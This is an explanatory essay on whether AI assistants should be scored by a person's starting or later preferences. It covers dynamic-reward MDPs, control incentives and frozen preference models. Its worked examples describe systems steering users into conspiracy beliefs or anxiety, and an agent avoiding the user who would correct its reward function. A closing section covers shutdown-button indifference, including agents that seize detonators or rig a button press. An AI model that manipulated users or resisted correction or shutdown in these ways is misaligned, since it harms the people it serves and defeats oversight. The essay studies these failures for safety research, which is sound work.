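# Indifference to Later Preferences in AI Systems Scored by a Person's Starting Preferences

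## Scoring an AI system by what a person wanted at the start

Designers usually judge an AI system that assists someone over a long period by what that person wants. But people change their minds, and the system itself may be one of the causes. One response is to judge everything the system does by the preferences the person had when it began to act. Under this rule, the system gains nothing by making the person easier to please. The rule also gives no weight to what the person later wants, or to whether they are content then.

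The choice between a person's starting and later preferences arises in everyday cases. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a woman, Alice, who for health reasons asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells the assistant to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. It is not obvious which instruction the assistant should follow. Suppose its developers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about health may well leave her more satisfied than constantly encouraging her to eat properly, and she would end up eating what she likes without guilt and approving of the result. But she might have been horrified by that result when she gave the first instruction.

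### States, actions and rewards

Most of the research frames the question in terms of reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program, the agent, tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns the step a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps over which rewards count. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over that horizon.

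*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which an agent moves about a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The state is the position of everything on the grid, the actions are moves, and the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The horizon also matters, because an agent with a horizon of five moves earns no reward from a diamond ten moves from the goal.

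An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) adds the person's preference state, θ, to the state of the world, s, and gives each θ its own reward function, R_θ. The preference state includes preferences in the narrow sense, but also beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person judges outcomes. The transition function takes the current s, the current θ and the action, and gives probabilities for the next s and the next θ together, so a single action can change the world, the person, or both.

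R_θ scores any step, including steps at which the person would be in a different preference state. For example, a sober man can have a firm opinion on whether his friends should hand him the car keys when he is drunk, and the reward function of his sober state includes that opinion.

Carroll and colleagues give a deliberately modest, informal definition of a person's reward function in a given state: it is whatever the best available technique for learning rewards would return if someone ran it on the person in that state. If the technique cannot distinguish a settled value from a bad mood or a false belief, a change of mood will count as a change of reward function. The researchers doubt that anyone will identify a single "true" reward function underneath, if there is one.

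With several reward functions, one policy is clearly best if it comes out best under every θ the person could reach. If no policy does, the DR-MDP is what Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which θ scores which step. Adding θ to the state and using a single reward function over the enlarged state doesn't avoid this decision, because that function must still put a value on a step about which two selves disagree. The most natural reading is that the self present at the time scores the step, but this is itself one of the contested answers. Choosing how to score whole histories is a moral judgement, and Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP with the history written into its state can represent any such choice once it is made.

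Two answers matter most here. The real-time objective scores each step by the preferences the person has at that moment:

Σₜ R_θt(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0, …, H−1.

The starting-preference objective, which Carroll and colleagues call the initial reward objective, scores every step by the preferences the person had at the outset:

Σₜ R_θ0(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0, …, H−1.

The formulas differ in one subscript.

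### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example in the 2024 paper shows how strongly that subscript can affect a system's behaviour. Bob begins in his natural state. At each step, an AI system can either show him conspiracy theories, which puts him in an influenced state for the next step, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Natural Bob scores each step of inaction +10 and each step of influence −100, even for steps when he would already believe the theories. Influenced Bob scores inaction −100 and influence +100, also regardless of his state at the time.

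Over three steps of real-time scoring, doing nothing earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Influencing Bob at every step earns −100 at the first step, because natural Bob is still the judge, and 100 at each of the next two, because he is by then a believer, for a total of 100. Mixed policies do worse. For instance, one idle step followed by two of influence earns 10 − 100 + 100 = 10. The best policy therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objected to this at the start. If natural Bob scores all three steps instead, inaction still earns 30 but influence earns −300, so the system leaves him alone.

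| Horizon | Real-time: always inaction | Real-time: always influence | Starting preferences: always inaction | Starting preferences: always influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 100 | −1,000 |

The result depends heavily on which moment counts as the start. If the system enters service when Bob is already a believer, θ0 is the influenced state. Three steps of influence then score 300 and three of inaction score −300, so the system keeps supplying him with conspiracy theories. The scores also don't determine which of a person's selves should have authority. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to work out. She scores a nudge −100 when tired and +100 when energised. Because she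 starts out tired, a system scored by her starting preferences doesn't nudge her. Many people who want Bob protected will want Diana nudged, although the two cases are mathematically identical.

A defender of real-time scoring may object that Bob's scores were chosen unfairly. If he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his penalty should be larger than −100, large enough to outweigh any later enthusiasm. The paper's reply is that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and natural Bob could raise his again, without end. This exchange assumes that a point from one self is worth the same as a point from another. Real-time scoring needs that assumption, but starting-preference scoring does not, because only one self gives scores.

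The assumption can lead a system to act against what a person prefers both before and after being influenced. In another example, a person's first self scores inaction 5 and influence 0, while the second self, which influence brings about, scores them 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction at every step. Scored in real time over three steps, inaction earns 15, whereas influencing twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system moves the person into the second state only because the second self gives higher scores. If the first self scores every step, the best policy is inaction.

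### Why designers freeze the preferences

Recommender systems, which choose what a user of a video or social media site sees next, are a concrete example of the worry. Their reward is usually some form of engagement, such as clicks, which depends on the user's preferences at the time. A recommender that plans over many steps is therefore pursuing something close to the real-time objective. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) argues that such a system has both the ability and a motive to change its users if the change raises its expected reward. A survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), reports a simulation in which a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, and then had steadier success with later ones that catered to the polarisation. Because the users were simulated, the result shows that an algorithm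 can find this strategy where it exists, but not how often this happens on real platforms.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, would rather give an AI system no incentive to steer preferences in any direction than reward it for the right sort of preferences. They call writing down which preferences are desirable an "unenviable task". There may be no defensible ranking of political views, for example, and it may be unethical to build one into a machine. Even where a ranking makes sense, one may not trust the designers to describe it. Scoring by the user's starting preferences helps avoid the incentive to steer them by cutting the direct link between later preferences and the score, so if the same events occur, a change in the user's tastes does not change the score.

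The idea is older than its application to people. Everitt and colleagues credit it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing "Gödel machines", programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the function that computes their reward. Such a program could raise its reward by editing that function. Schmidhuber's solution was to have the program evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. They also write it as a change of subscript, from Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) to Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), where Θ is the setting of the reward function and k is the moment of decision.

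In the rocks and diamonds example, the grid now has switches that flip the reward for each kind of object between +1 and −1, and a user who resets both to the intended values whenever the agent passes. The agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly rewards rocks. An ordinary agent sets both switches to +1 and collects everything. What a current-reward agent does depends on how it predicts its own later actions. If it takes into account that a new reward function would change those actions, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, so the mistake remains. If it plans as though its present function would govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches. The user then corrects the function as the agent passes, and the agent gathers diamonds.

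This scheme differs from the starting-preference objective in two ways. First, a current-reward agent consults its reward function anew at every decision, so k moves forward with time, whereas the starting-preference objective holds k at zero. Second, Schmidhuber was freezing a piece of software rather than a person's preferences. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that ignores future changes to its reward function has no reason to influence that function, but their result requires, among other things, that the function be "private", meaning that it does not directly affect the state of the world. A reward function written in code can meet that condition, but a person's preferences generally cannot, because people act on them.

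*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) extended this approach to people. It proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for the user's actual clicks. Farquhar and colleagues later named this the frozen preference model. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) added the practical condition that the model must predict what the original user would click, without the influence of posts the user has read since. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered it on its own.

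That condition is easy to break. Designers commonly fit such models to past clicks, and *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that a change in how people react to recommended content then also changes the predicted clicks, so the freeze is incomplete. Farquhar and colleagues treat the frozen preference model and current-reward-function optimisation as the same operation, which holds the sensitive variable at a fixed value while computing the score, whatever actually happens to it. They offer this as a heuristic for cases where designers can record the initial state and expect relatively little change, which makes it a poor fit for an assistant that someone uses for years.

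### Which training methods resemble it

Developers rarely state which of a person's changing preferences their training serves, so this has to be inferred from the source of the reward. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on the DR-MDP, concludes from it that existing methods each favour a person's preferences at different moments. Recommenders that learn from live clicks come close to the real-time objective. According to Carroll and colleagues, the method closest to the starting-preference objective has two phases. Developers first train a reward model to predict how people would rate the system's behaviour. They then hold that model fixed and use reinforcement learning over long interactions to train a system that scores well on it.

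In their example, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot. The developers train a reward model on his current preferences, including his approval of some unhealthy patterns of thought. They then train the chatbot on simulated conversations to maximise its long-run score from that model. The chatbot would probably encourage those patterns, even if Charlie was bound to question them later.

The reward model matches the person's starting preferences, θ0, only under fairly strong assumptions. Giving feedback must not itself change the person's preferences, or the reward model will capture preferences later than θ0. The system must have enough information to identify the preference state of the person giving feedback. Different people in the same state must change in the same ways, and the training must cover the states users may start in. In practice, developers often pool the judgements of many raters,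 who may be assessing conversations they took no part in. Carroll and colleagues think the reward model then reflects a fixed mixture of preference states, which may not match any state a person could reach. The user's later preferences still don't affect such a score, but there is much less reason to think it represents what the user wanted at first.

In 2024, long-horizon training of language models on a person's starting preferences was seen more as a plausible set-up than as standard practice. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback generally optimised only the next response, a horizon of one conversational turn. Since then, several groups have published methods that train over whole conversations. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) has language models converse in self-play and rewards them at the end according to the outcome. *MIMESIS* (2026) first trains a user simulator, a language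 model that plays the human side, then freezes it and trains the agent against it. For each task, the method samples a group of complete conversations and reinforces the agent's responses according to how their rewards compare with the rest of the group. Methods for scoring long conversations lag somewhat behind. *MUSIC* (2025) found that the standard data for training reward models mostly contrast conversations in their final turn, which makes it harder for the models to learn what a good conversation looks like as a whole.

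"Frozen" means something weaker in this work than in a frozen preference model. The simulator's parameters are fixed, but the agent can still persuade the simulated person to want something else during a conversation. Which preferences the agent is scored by therefore depends on what the reward measures. A reward for completing the task that the user brought to the conversation comes close to R_θ0, while a verdict from the simulated user at the end would score the agent by the user's final preferences. *MIMESIS* combines task rewards with coaching notes on individual responses, drawn from the simulator's thoughts and reactions, and those notes can carry some of the real-time signal.

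Much recent work tries to keep simulated users from changing. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) gives each simulated user an intent at the start and rewards the simulator for keeping to it and for sounding natural. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards consistency with an assigned persona, and *MUSE* (2026) scores each utterance against a set profile and averages the scores over the session. Consistency matters because a simulated customer who forgets why they called is of little use in training. But if a simulated user's θ never changes, θt equals θ0 at every step, and each conversation gets the same total under both objectives. Training with such users therefore cannot show which objective the finished system will follow when a person's preferences do change.

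## What indifference to later preferences means, and what it does not

The starting-preference objective gives the same total whether or not a person's preferences change, provided everything else happens in the same way. This is the sense in which a system can be indifferent to later preferences. More exactly, suppose two histories have the same states of the world, the same actions and the same starting preferences, θ0. An objective is indifferent to later preferences if it always gives two such histories the same score, however their later preferences, θ1, θ2 and so on, differ.

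The proof that the starting-preference objective has this property takes two lines:

1. The score of a history is Σₜ R_θ0(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), a sum that contains θ0, the states and the actions, but none of θ1, θ2, …, θH.
2. The two histories agree on everything in the sum, so their scores are equal.

Suppose an AI system shows Bob conspiracy theories at all three steps. In one history he comes to believe them after the first step, and in another he stays sceptical throughout. Both histories score −300 by his starting preferences. Under real-time scoring, the first scores 100 and the second −300, so the system has an incentive to convert him. Two policies also have the same expected starting-preference score if each sequence of events is as likely under one as under the other, even if they affect the person's mind differently.

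The proof depends on R_θ0 taking only states and actions as inputs. Everitt and colleagues call such a reward function "state-based" in their work on reward tampering. But people often have views about who they will become. Natural Bob may dread being a believer even if nobody ever shows him another conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot directly record this, and can only give a low score to the actions that would convert him. They suggest that it might be useful to add reward functions that score changes from one preference state to another. Such a function would put θ1 and its successors back into the sum, so the objective would no longer be indifferent to them.

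Designers must also decide what counts as a change in a person's mind and what counts as an event in the world. If Bob's new beliefs lead him to fall out with his sister, the quarrel is an event, and the system can score it by his starting preferences. Indifference covers only the change of mind itself, with its consequences held fixed, though in practice a change of mind usually affects what happens next.

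### No value, no incentive, no change

Starting-preference scoring guarantees that a system places no value on later preferences. It does not guarantee two other claims that are easily confused with this one: that the system has no control incentive over those preferences, and that its actions leave them unchanged. A system has a control incentive over a variable if changing that variable is a means to a higher score.

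A system that places no value on a person's later preferences can still have a control incentive over them, and it can change them even without such an incentive. Similarly, a delivery firm places no value on petrol in itself but buys it because its vans need it, and the vans give off fumes even though the firm gains nothing from them. If later preferences affect what a person does, changing them can be a means to events that the starting self scores highly, much as petrol is a means to deliveries. If they don't affect the score even indirectly, they may still change as a by-product of something else, just as fumes are a by-product of deliveries.

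Carroll and colleagues say that starting-preference scoring is usually motivated by the first of these mistakes, the inference that an agent should have no incentive to change preferences if its objective ignores such changes. They reject that inference. Farquhar and colleagues aim to remove control incentives, so that an agent does not intend to affect some part of the world. They distinguish this agent from one that tries not to influence that part and from one that tries to keep it constant.

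### Finding control incentives in a diagram

Researchers draw causal influence diagrams to work out which variables are useful as means. Each variable is a node, drawn as a square if it is one of the agent's decisions, a diamond if it is part of the agent's score (a utility node), and a circle otherwise. A solid arrow runs from a possible cause to its direct effect, and a dotted arrow runs into a decision from something the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

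In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define a control incentive by means of a thought experiment. Take an agent that follows its best policy. Now suppose that a variable X took the value it would have had under some other decision, d, while every effect of the actual decision that does not run through X stayed the same. If the agent's expected score would then be different, and this is so for every best policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over X. In symbols, where U is the total score and π* any best policy, the condition is

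E_π*[U with X set as under d] ≠ E_π*[U],

with both expectations taking into account what the agent knows when it decides.

A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path leads from the decision, through X, to a utility node (decision → … → X → … → score). Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the score, so the imagined substitution changes nothing. Conversely, Everitt and colleagues show how to construct, for any diagram with such a path, a case in which the agent has the incentive.

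However, a path shows only that an incentive is possible, because the effect an arrow marks may be zero in a particular case. The reward-tampering paper therefore uses these diagrams only to establish that an agent lacks a certain instrumental goal.

A recommender system is a simple example. The posts it shows influence a user's opinions, and both posts and opinions influence clicks. If the system is scored on clicks, its posts can therefore affect the score by changing the user's opinions. If it is instead scored by a frozen preference model, which predicts clicks from the user's original opinions, changing those opinions no longer affects the score. The system then has a control incentive over the predicted clicks, so it keeps supplying posts that the original user would have liked, but it has no control incentive over the user's present opinions.

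The original opinions still affect the predicted clicks, and a system that could choose them would choose ones that are easy to satisfy. *Agent Incentives* calls this positive "value of control". But the opinions carry no control incentive, because they were in place before the system made any decision, so no path leads from a decision to them. A 2019 definition missed this distinction. According to *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, 2020), it included events that an agent cannot feasibly bring about, and so overstated the incentives that shape the agent's behaviour.

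Under starting-preference scoring, θ0 is beyond the system's influence only if it is set before the system acts. Suppose developers record a user's "starting" preferences afresh every month. This month's actions can then influence next month's record, so a system scored over both months can influence the preferences used to score it.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) notes that earlier mathematical work on these criteria covered only a single agent making a single decision. An assistant makes many decisions, so researchers usually treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, or fix in advance what the agent will do later.

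### The path that freezing leaves open

Under the real-time objective, a short path runs from the system's action to the person's next preference state and from there to the score, because that state supplies the next reward function. Freezing the preferences at θ0 removes the last arrow. But a longer path may remain:

action → later preferences → what the person does → state of the world → score.

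Farquhar and colleagues warn that leaving a sensitive variable out of the reward function is not enough, because incentives emerge when that variable interacts with the rest of the world.

Everitt and colleagues block the longer path by assuming that the reward function is private. In a diagram, this means no arrow leads from the reward function to any state of the world. The assumption is plausible in their grid of rocks and diamonds, where flipping a switch changes how many points a rock earns but does not move the rock. But it can fail, even for software, if others can inspect an agent's reward function and use it to decide how to treat the agent. The agent may then want to change the function to convince them that it is inclined to cooperate.

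People's preferences break the assumption because they guide what people eat, buy, say and vote for, all of which the starting self may have scored. An assistant also needs the user's help to achieve many of the user's goals, since it can't exercise, study or drink water for them. The more its results depend on the user's efforts, the more useful the user's motivation becomes as a means to those results.

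Another path runs through the system's own later actions. If an assistant follows its user's current instructions, a change of mind today will alter what it does tomorrow. Such a path is why one of Everitt and colleagues' agents avoids the user who would correct its reward function. The equivalent for an assistant would be to discourage its user from changing their mind.

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which starting-preference scoring rewards a system for changing someone's preferences. A man, again called Charlie, drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two. His starting self scores drinking one unit −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can leave him alone, or it can convince him that he should drink three or four units by making him anxious about dehydration. If he aims for three, he drinks two. His starting self wanted exactly that and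 scores it 0, so the system makes him anxious. His later self, who worries about his water intake and still misses his new target, scores the same outcome −5.

Charlie's preferences meet the definition of a control incentive. If the warnings had left his target at two units, he would have kept drinking one, and the score would have stayed at −1. The warnings raise the score only because they change what he wants. The objective is still indifferent to his later preferences in the exact sense, because if he had somehow come to drink two units without any anxiety, the score would also have been 0. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is a little implausible, but a simpler one in the same paper, about a man whose assistant pushes him into becoming a poet, shows the same problem.

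A control incentive can also be a reason to stop preferences from changing. In another of their examples, a robot and a person cook together in a simulated kitchen. The person wants the team to score well, and she also enjoys delivering plates but not handling onions. Doing either job makes her like it more, and handling a single onion is enough to make her value the two equally. She would then spend more time on onions, and her starting self would rate the result lower. A robot scored by her starting preferences therefore has a reason to block her way to the pot if, by those preferences, the plates she would otherwise deliver are worth more than what the onion would add to the team's score.

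### Closing the path, and what happens anyway

Designers can also try to close the path through people's behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues propose a path-specific objective, which scores what would have happened if the sensitive variable had taken a value that the agent's action does not affect. If that value is Charlie's original target, he drinks one unit in the imagined events whether or not the system frightens him, so frightening him does not raise the system's score.

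In their illustration, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1. The short route earns 10, but someone is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and takes the short route. An agent whose score assumes that the person is still on the path takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this second agent takes the short route. It will therefore take advantage of the change but will not cause it for that purpose.

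The drawback is that the score no longer reflects what actually happens. If the system teaches Charlie something true about his health, and he drinks more as a result, it gets no credit for that either. The imagined events are also hard to estimate. Beyond a single time step, experiments cannot in general identify them, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

Even if this works perfectly, the person's preferences may still change. Suppose a recommender keeps showing a user sailing videos because he originally liked them, and his mild interest becomes an obsession. The recommender's score would have been the same if his tastes had stayed the same, so it has no control incentive over them, and they changed as a by-product. How likely such by-products are to do harm depends on stability, Farquhar and colleagues' term for a state's robustness against actions not aimed at it.

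### Two meanings of "incentive"

Researchers disagree about whether to say that the sailing recommender has an incentive to change its user's tastes. For Carroll and colleagues, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person's preferences, whether or not this helps to raise the score. They define influence relative to a no-action baseline, which is the set of probabilities for the different ways the preferences could have developed if the system had done nothing. A policy influences the preferences if it leads to different probabilities.

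Their example is an objective that rewards a policy only for its entropy, a measure of how random it is. The best policy chooses its actions entirely at random. If random actions happen to push a person's preferences away from the baseline, the objective creates an incentive for influence under this definition, even though the reward has nothing to do with the person.

Everitt, Farquhar and their colleagues use "incentive" only for means to reward. In the reward-tampering paper, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event only if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. *Agent Incentives* explicitly excludes side effects, even those that all optimal policies share. By this standard, neither the random policy nor the sailing recommender has an incentive to change anyone's preferences.

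Carroll and colleagues' definition leaves out some control incentives, so it is not simply a broader version of the same concept. Suppose Charlie had already drunk the two units he wanted, and making him anxious could only lead him to drink too much. The best policy would be to do nothing, which by definition matches the baseline, so their definition would exclude this case. There would still be a control incentive, because changing his preferences would lower the score, and the formal definition of a control incentive covers losses as well as gains.

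| Case | Control incentive over preferences? | Does every best policy move preferences off the baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie drinks too little, and anxiety makes him drink enough | Yes | Yes |
| Charlie already drinks enough, and anxiety would make him drink too much | Yes | No |
| The objective rewards only randomness, and random actions affect preferences | No | Yes |
| Bob's natural self scores every step | No | No |

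The definition based on means to reward is more useful for designing an objective. A designer can often apply it knowing only which variables affect which, and it shows which arrow to remove from the diagram. Once the path is gone, a more capable agent has no more reason to exploit it than a less capable one. But the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, or whether people's preferences will change anyway.

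The definition based on the no-action baseline suits someone deciding whether to release a system, because it depends on whether optimising the objective will change people. Carroll and colleagues chose it partly because they doubt that side effects are as harmless as the narrower usage tends to imply. Applying it requires knowing how people's preferences respond to the system and what would have happened without it, and both are hard to establish. Finding that optimising the objective will change people also doesn't settle the remedy. Charlie's assistant needs a different objective because its present one rewards it for making him anxious, but the sailing recommender has no such reward to remove.

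### A button that an agent has no reason to press or protect

Research on shutting down AI systems has dealt with a similar kind of indifference since at least 2010. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person with a detonator who is ready to destroy the AI if it turns against humanity. The AI could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wants to make the AI indifferent to the explosion instead.

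He ties the detonation to a chance event, such as a quantum measurement. For any history up to that event, let E₁ be the set of worlds in which the event has one outcome and E₀ the set in which it has the other. He leaves the utilities of the worlds in E₀ alone, and changes those in E₁ from u to

u − U(E₁) + U(E₀),

where U is the average utility of a set, weighted by probability. Both sets then have the same average. Armstrong proves that the agent's decisions before the event do not depend on how likely each outcome is.

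Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the idea to a shutdown button. Their agent takes an action, a, after which the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent then acts once more. A function U_N scores its normal task, and U_S rewards it for shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives U_N. If someone does, it receives U_S + f(a), where

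f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

The second term cancels the utility the agent expects from shutting down, and the first replaces it with the utility it could have expected from carrying on. Its expected utility is therefore E[U_N | no press; a] whether or not there is a press, so it will not give up any U_N, however little, to make a press more or less likely.

Starting-preference scoring leaves later preferences out of the sum but does nothing about their consequences. Utility indifference goes further by adding a term to the agent's utility that offsets those consequences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem by Elliott Thornley that shows why leaving something out is not enough. Thornley's agent does not care whether it has interfered with its shutdown button, only about the prospects that follow. Under several further assumptions about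 its preferences and planning, it will reliably prevent a press if it prefers the prospects it expects without one, and cause a press if it prefers those it expects with one. It therefore has a control incentive over the button despite placing no value on it, just as Charlie's assistant does over his preferences.

Even with the offsetting adjustment to its utility, an agent can still have an incentive to press or disable its button. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) considers an agent that makes cars. The agent puts its resources into cars because pressing or disabling the button brings it no extra utility. But if doing either also happens to increase car production, the adjustment does not cancel that gain.

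Soares and colleagues describe a subtler problem. Suppose an agent receives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent expects 5 if it only watches, but 10 if it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. This is because it calculates its expected utility on the condition that the button isn't pressed, and with the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads.

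An agent that leaves the shutdown button alone may still fail to protect it. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take slightly more work. The agent won't do this work. Soares and colleagues prove that if one action is better than another by ε under U_N and worse by δ under U_S, the agent will choose it no matter how small ε is or how large δ is. *Human Control* (2023) likewise finds that utility-indifferent agents do not prepare for the possibility of a shutdown instruction, and may therefore build other agents that resist one.

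A person's later self is in the same position as the button. Suppose the starting self rates one plan better than another by ε, and the later self rates it worse by δ. A system with the starting-preference objective will choose the first plan no matter how small ε is or how large δ is, because δ does not appear in the sum. If calm advice and frightening Charlie would get him to drink the same amount of water, the system has no reason to prefer the advice, and it will frighten him if that would bring him even slightly closer to his original target.

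## Later selves left frustrated, and whether their complaint counts

In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, although his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he did start, he would find that he disliked the life. The system scores every step by Derek's starting preferences, so its best policy is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as it runs. Once he is a poet, Derek scores his life −10 per step, but the system's total does not include those scores.

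Real-time scoring would have spared Derek, because each unhappy step would have counted against the plan. The case of Bob and the conspiracy theories was the reverse, because there real-time scoring caused the harm. A shorter horizon would not have helped Derek either. A system that looks only one step ahead, and uses his preferences at that step, still pushes him towards poetry because he is still ambitious then. Carroll and colleagues consider both results undesirable, but they add that this is their own moral judgement and that readers may object to it.

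### How large the loss can be

Following someone's starting preferences can lead to arbitrarily bad results by real-time scores, as a simplified version of Derek's case shows. At each of H steps, the system either keeps Derek at his poetry or leaves him to his old life. Ambitious Derek scores a step of poetry +1 and a step of his old life 0. One step of poetry changes him, and from then on he scores poetry −k and his old life 0, where k can be any positive number. If the system never intervenes, he stays ambitious.

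By his starting preferences, H steps of poetry earn H points, and any plan with idle steps in it earns less. The number k appears nowhere in this calculation, so constant poetry is the best plan whether later Derek finds it mildly tedious or unbearable. Under real-time scoring the same plan earns

1 − k(H − 1),

because ambitious Derek scores the first step and the unhappy poet scores the rest. For any horizon of at least two steps and any positive number M, setting k = (M + 1)/(H − 1) brings this total down to exactly −M, while doing nothing would have earned 0. With ten steps and k = 10, the system records +10 and the real-time total is −89. With k = 1,000, the system still records +10, and the real-time total is −8,999.

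Designers could confine every score to a range, such as −1 to +1. This limits the loss at each step, but the system will still keep Derek at the minimum score for the whole horizon.

These totals, like any real-time total, depend on the assumption that one self's points are worth the same as another's. Without that assumption, k = 10 and k = 1,000 could describe the same man on two different scales. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018), a book on how to make decisions when one's values may change, has a chapter on whether such comparisons are possible. One method it considers, the Zero-One Rule, rescales each self's scores so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. Later Derek then scores poetry 0 and his old life 1 whatever the value of k, so the loss is no longer unbounded. He still ranks poetry below his old life at every step, and the system still keeps him at poetry.

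The totals also assume that one can judge a stretch of life by adding up its steps. Parfit points out that someone might prefer one whole life to another even though it contains less total fulfilment, as with couples who leap off cliffs at the height of their ecstasy. Derek might look back on an unhappy career and still think it the better life. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are contested. They cite the economists Robert Strotz and Thomas Schelling, as well as Parfit, on comparing a person's selves at different times, and Parfit and the philosopher James Griffin on adding up well-being. In their own framework, they accept addition and try to stay neutral on comparison.

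### The case for the later self

Whether Derek's misery is a fault in the objective depends on whether his later complaint should count. An argument that it should goes like this:

1. Somebody has to live through the steps that the system is planning, and after the first step that person is the later Derek.
2. How well a life goes for someone depends on how they feel about it while they are leading it.
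3. Ambitious Derek's opinion of a poet's life is an opinion about a life he is not leading.
4. So the evidence about how well the plan goes for Derek is the later self's score, and the starting-preference objective leaves that out.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, asks what someone should do who is thinking of getting married and knows that they will prefer to be single if they marry and married if they stay single. Bykvist concludes that prudence should judge each life by your attitude to it "when you are actually leading it" and ignore any feelings you would have about it only if you were not living it. On this test, Derek's life as a poet gets the low score he would give it as a poet, and his old life gets the score he would give it if he went on living it, so the assistant should leave him alone.

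On its own, though, this test works badly when someone else can manufacture the feelings. Bob the believer is delighted with his life, and it goes better by his standards than natural Bob's life did by natural Bob's standards. Bykvist is writing about prudence, or what is good for a person who is choosing for themselves. Someone deciding whether to marry is not usually trying to trick their future self into contentment, but an AI system that gained from a user's contentment might try to trick the user into it.

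Another difficulty with the marriage case is that the married self prefers single life and the single self prefers married life, so their preferences alone can't rank the two lives. We have to compare how good or bad each life is for the person living it. Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that we risk incoherence if preferences determine what is better for us and desires determine what is good for us. A defender of the later self needs an account of well-being that avoids this, and also needs the comparison between selves that the derivation above assumed.

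Someone could also reject the second premise. Parfit contrasts theories on which only how a life feels matters with what he calls the Success Theory, on which a life goes better when the person's desires about it really come true. If my strongest desire is to solve a scientific problem, the first kind of theory implies that falsely believing I have solved it is just as good for me as solving it. The Success Theory implies that it is worse. Derek wanted to be a poet even if it brought him no happiness, so he may have cared more about the poems than about how it would feel to write them. If so, his unhappiness is a drawback of getting what he wanted, and it doesn't show that he was wrong to want it.

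A weaker argument claims only that the later self should count for something. Pettigrew proposes that people choose by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. The weights can differ, and he gives reasons for putting more weight on selves whose outlook is closer to one's present one. In Derek's case, let the later self have weight w and the starting self 1 − w. A step of poetry for the unhappy poet is then worth

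(1 − w) × 1 − w × k,

which beats the old life only if k is less than (1 − w)/w. If the later self has a tenth of the weight, the limit is 9, and a score of −10 is just enough to stop the plan. If he has a hundredth, the limit is 99. The starting-preference objective is the special case in which w is exactly zero, and only there does the limit vanish.

Even a very small weight on later Derek's score therefore rules out the worst outcomes, if both selves' scores are on the same scale. But with that weight, a system could also raise its total by making later Derek easier to please, which designers froze the preferences to prevent.

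### The case for the starting self

People sometimes have good reason to overrule themselves in advance, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. That instruction would be useless if a later request were enough to cancel it, because it was meant to guard against those requests.

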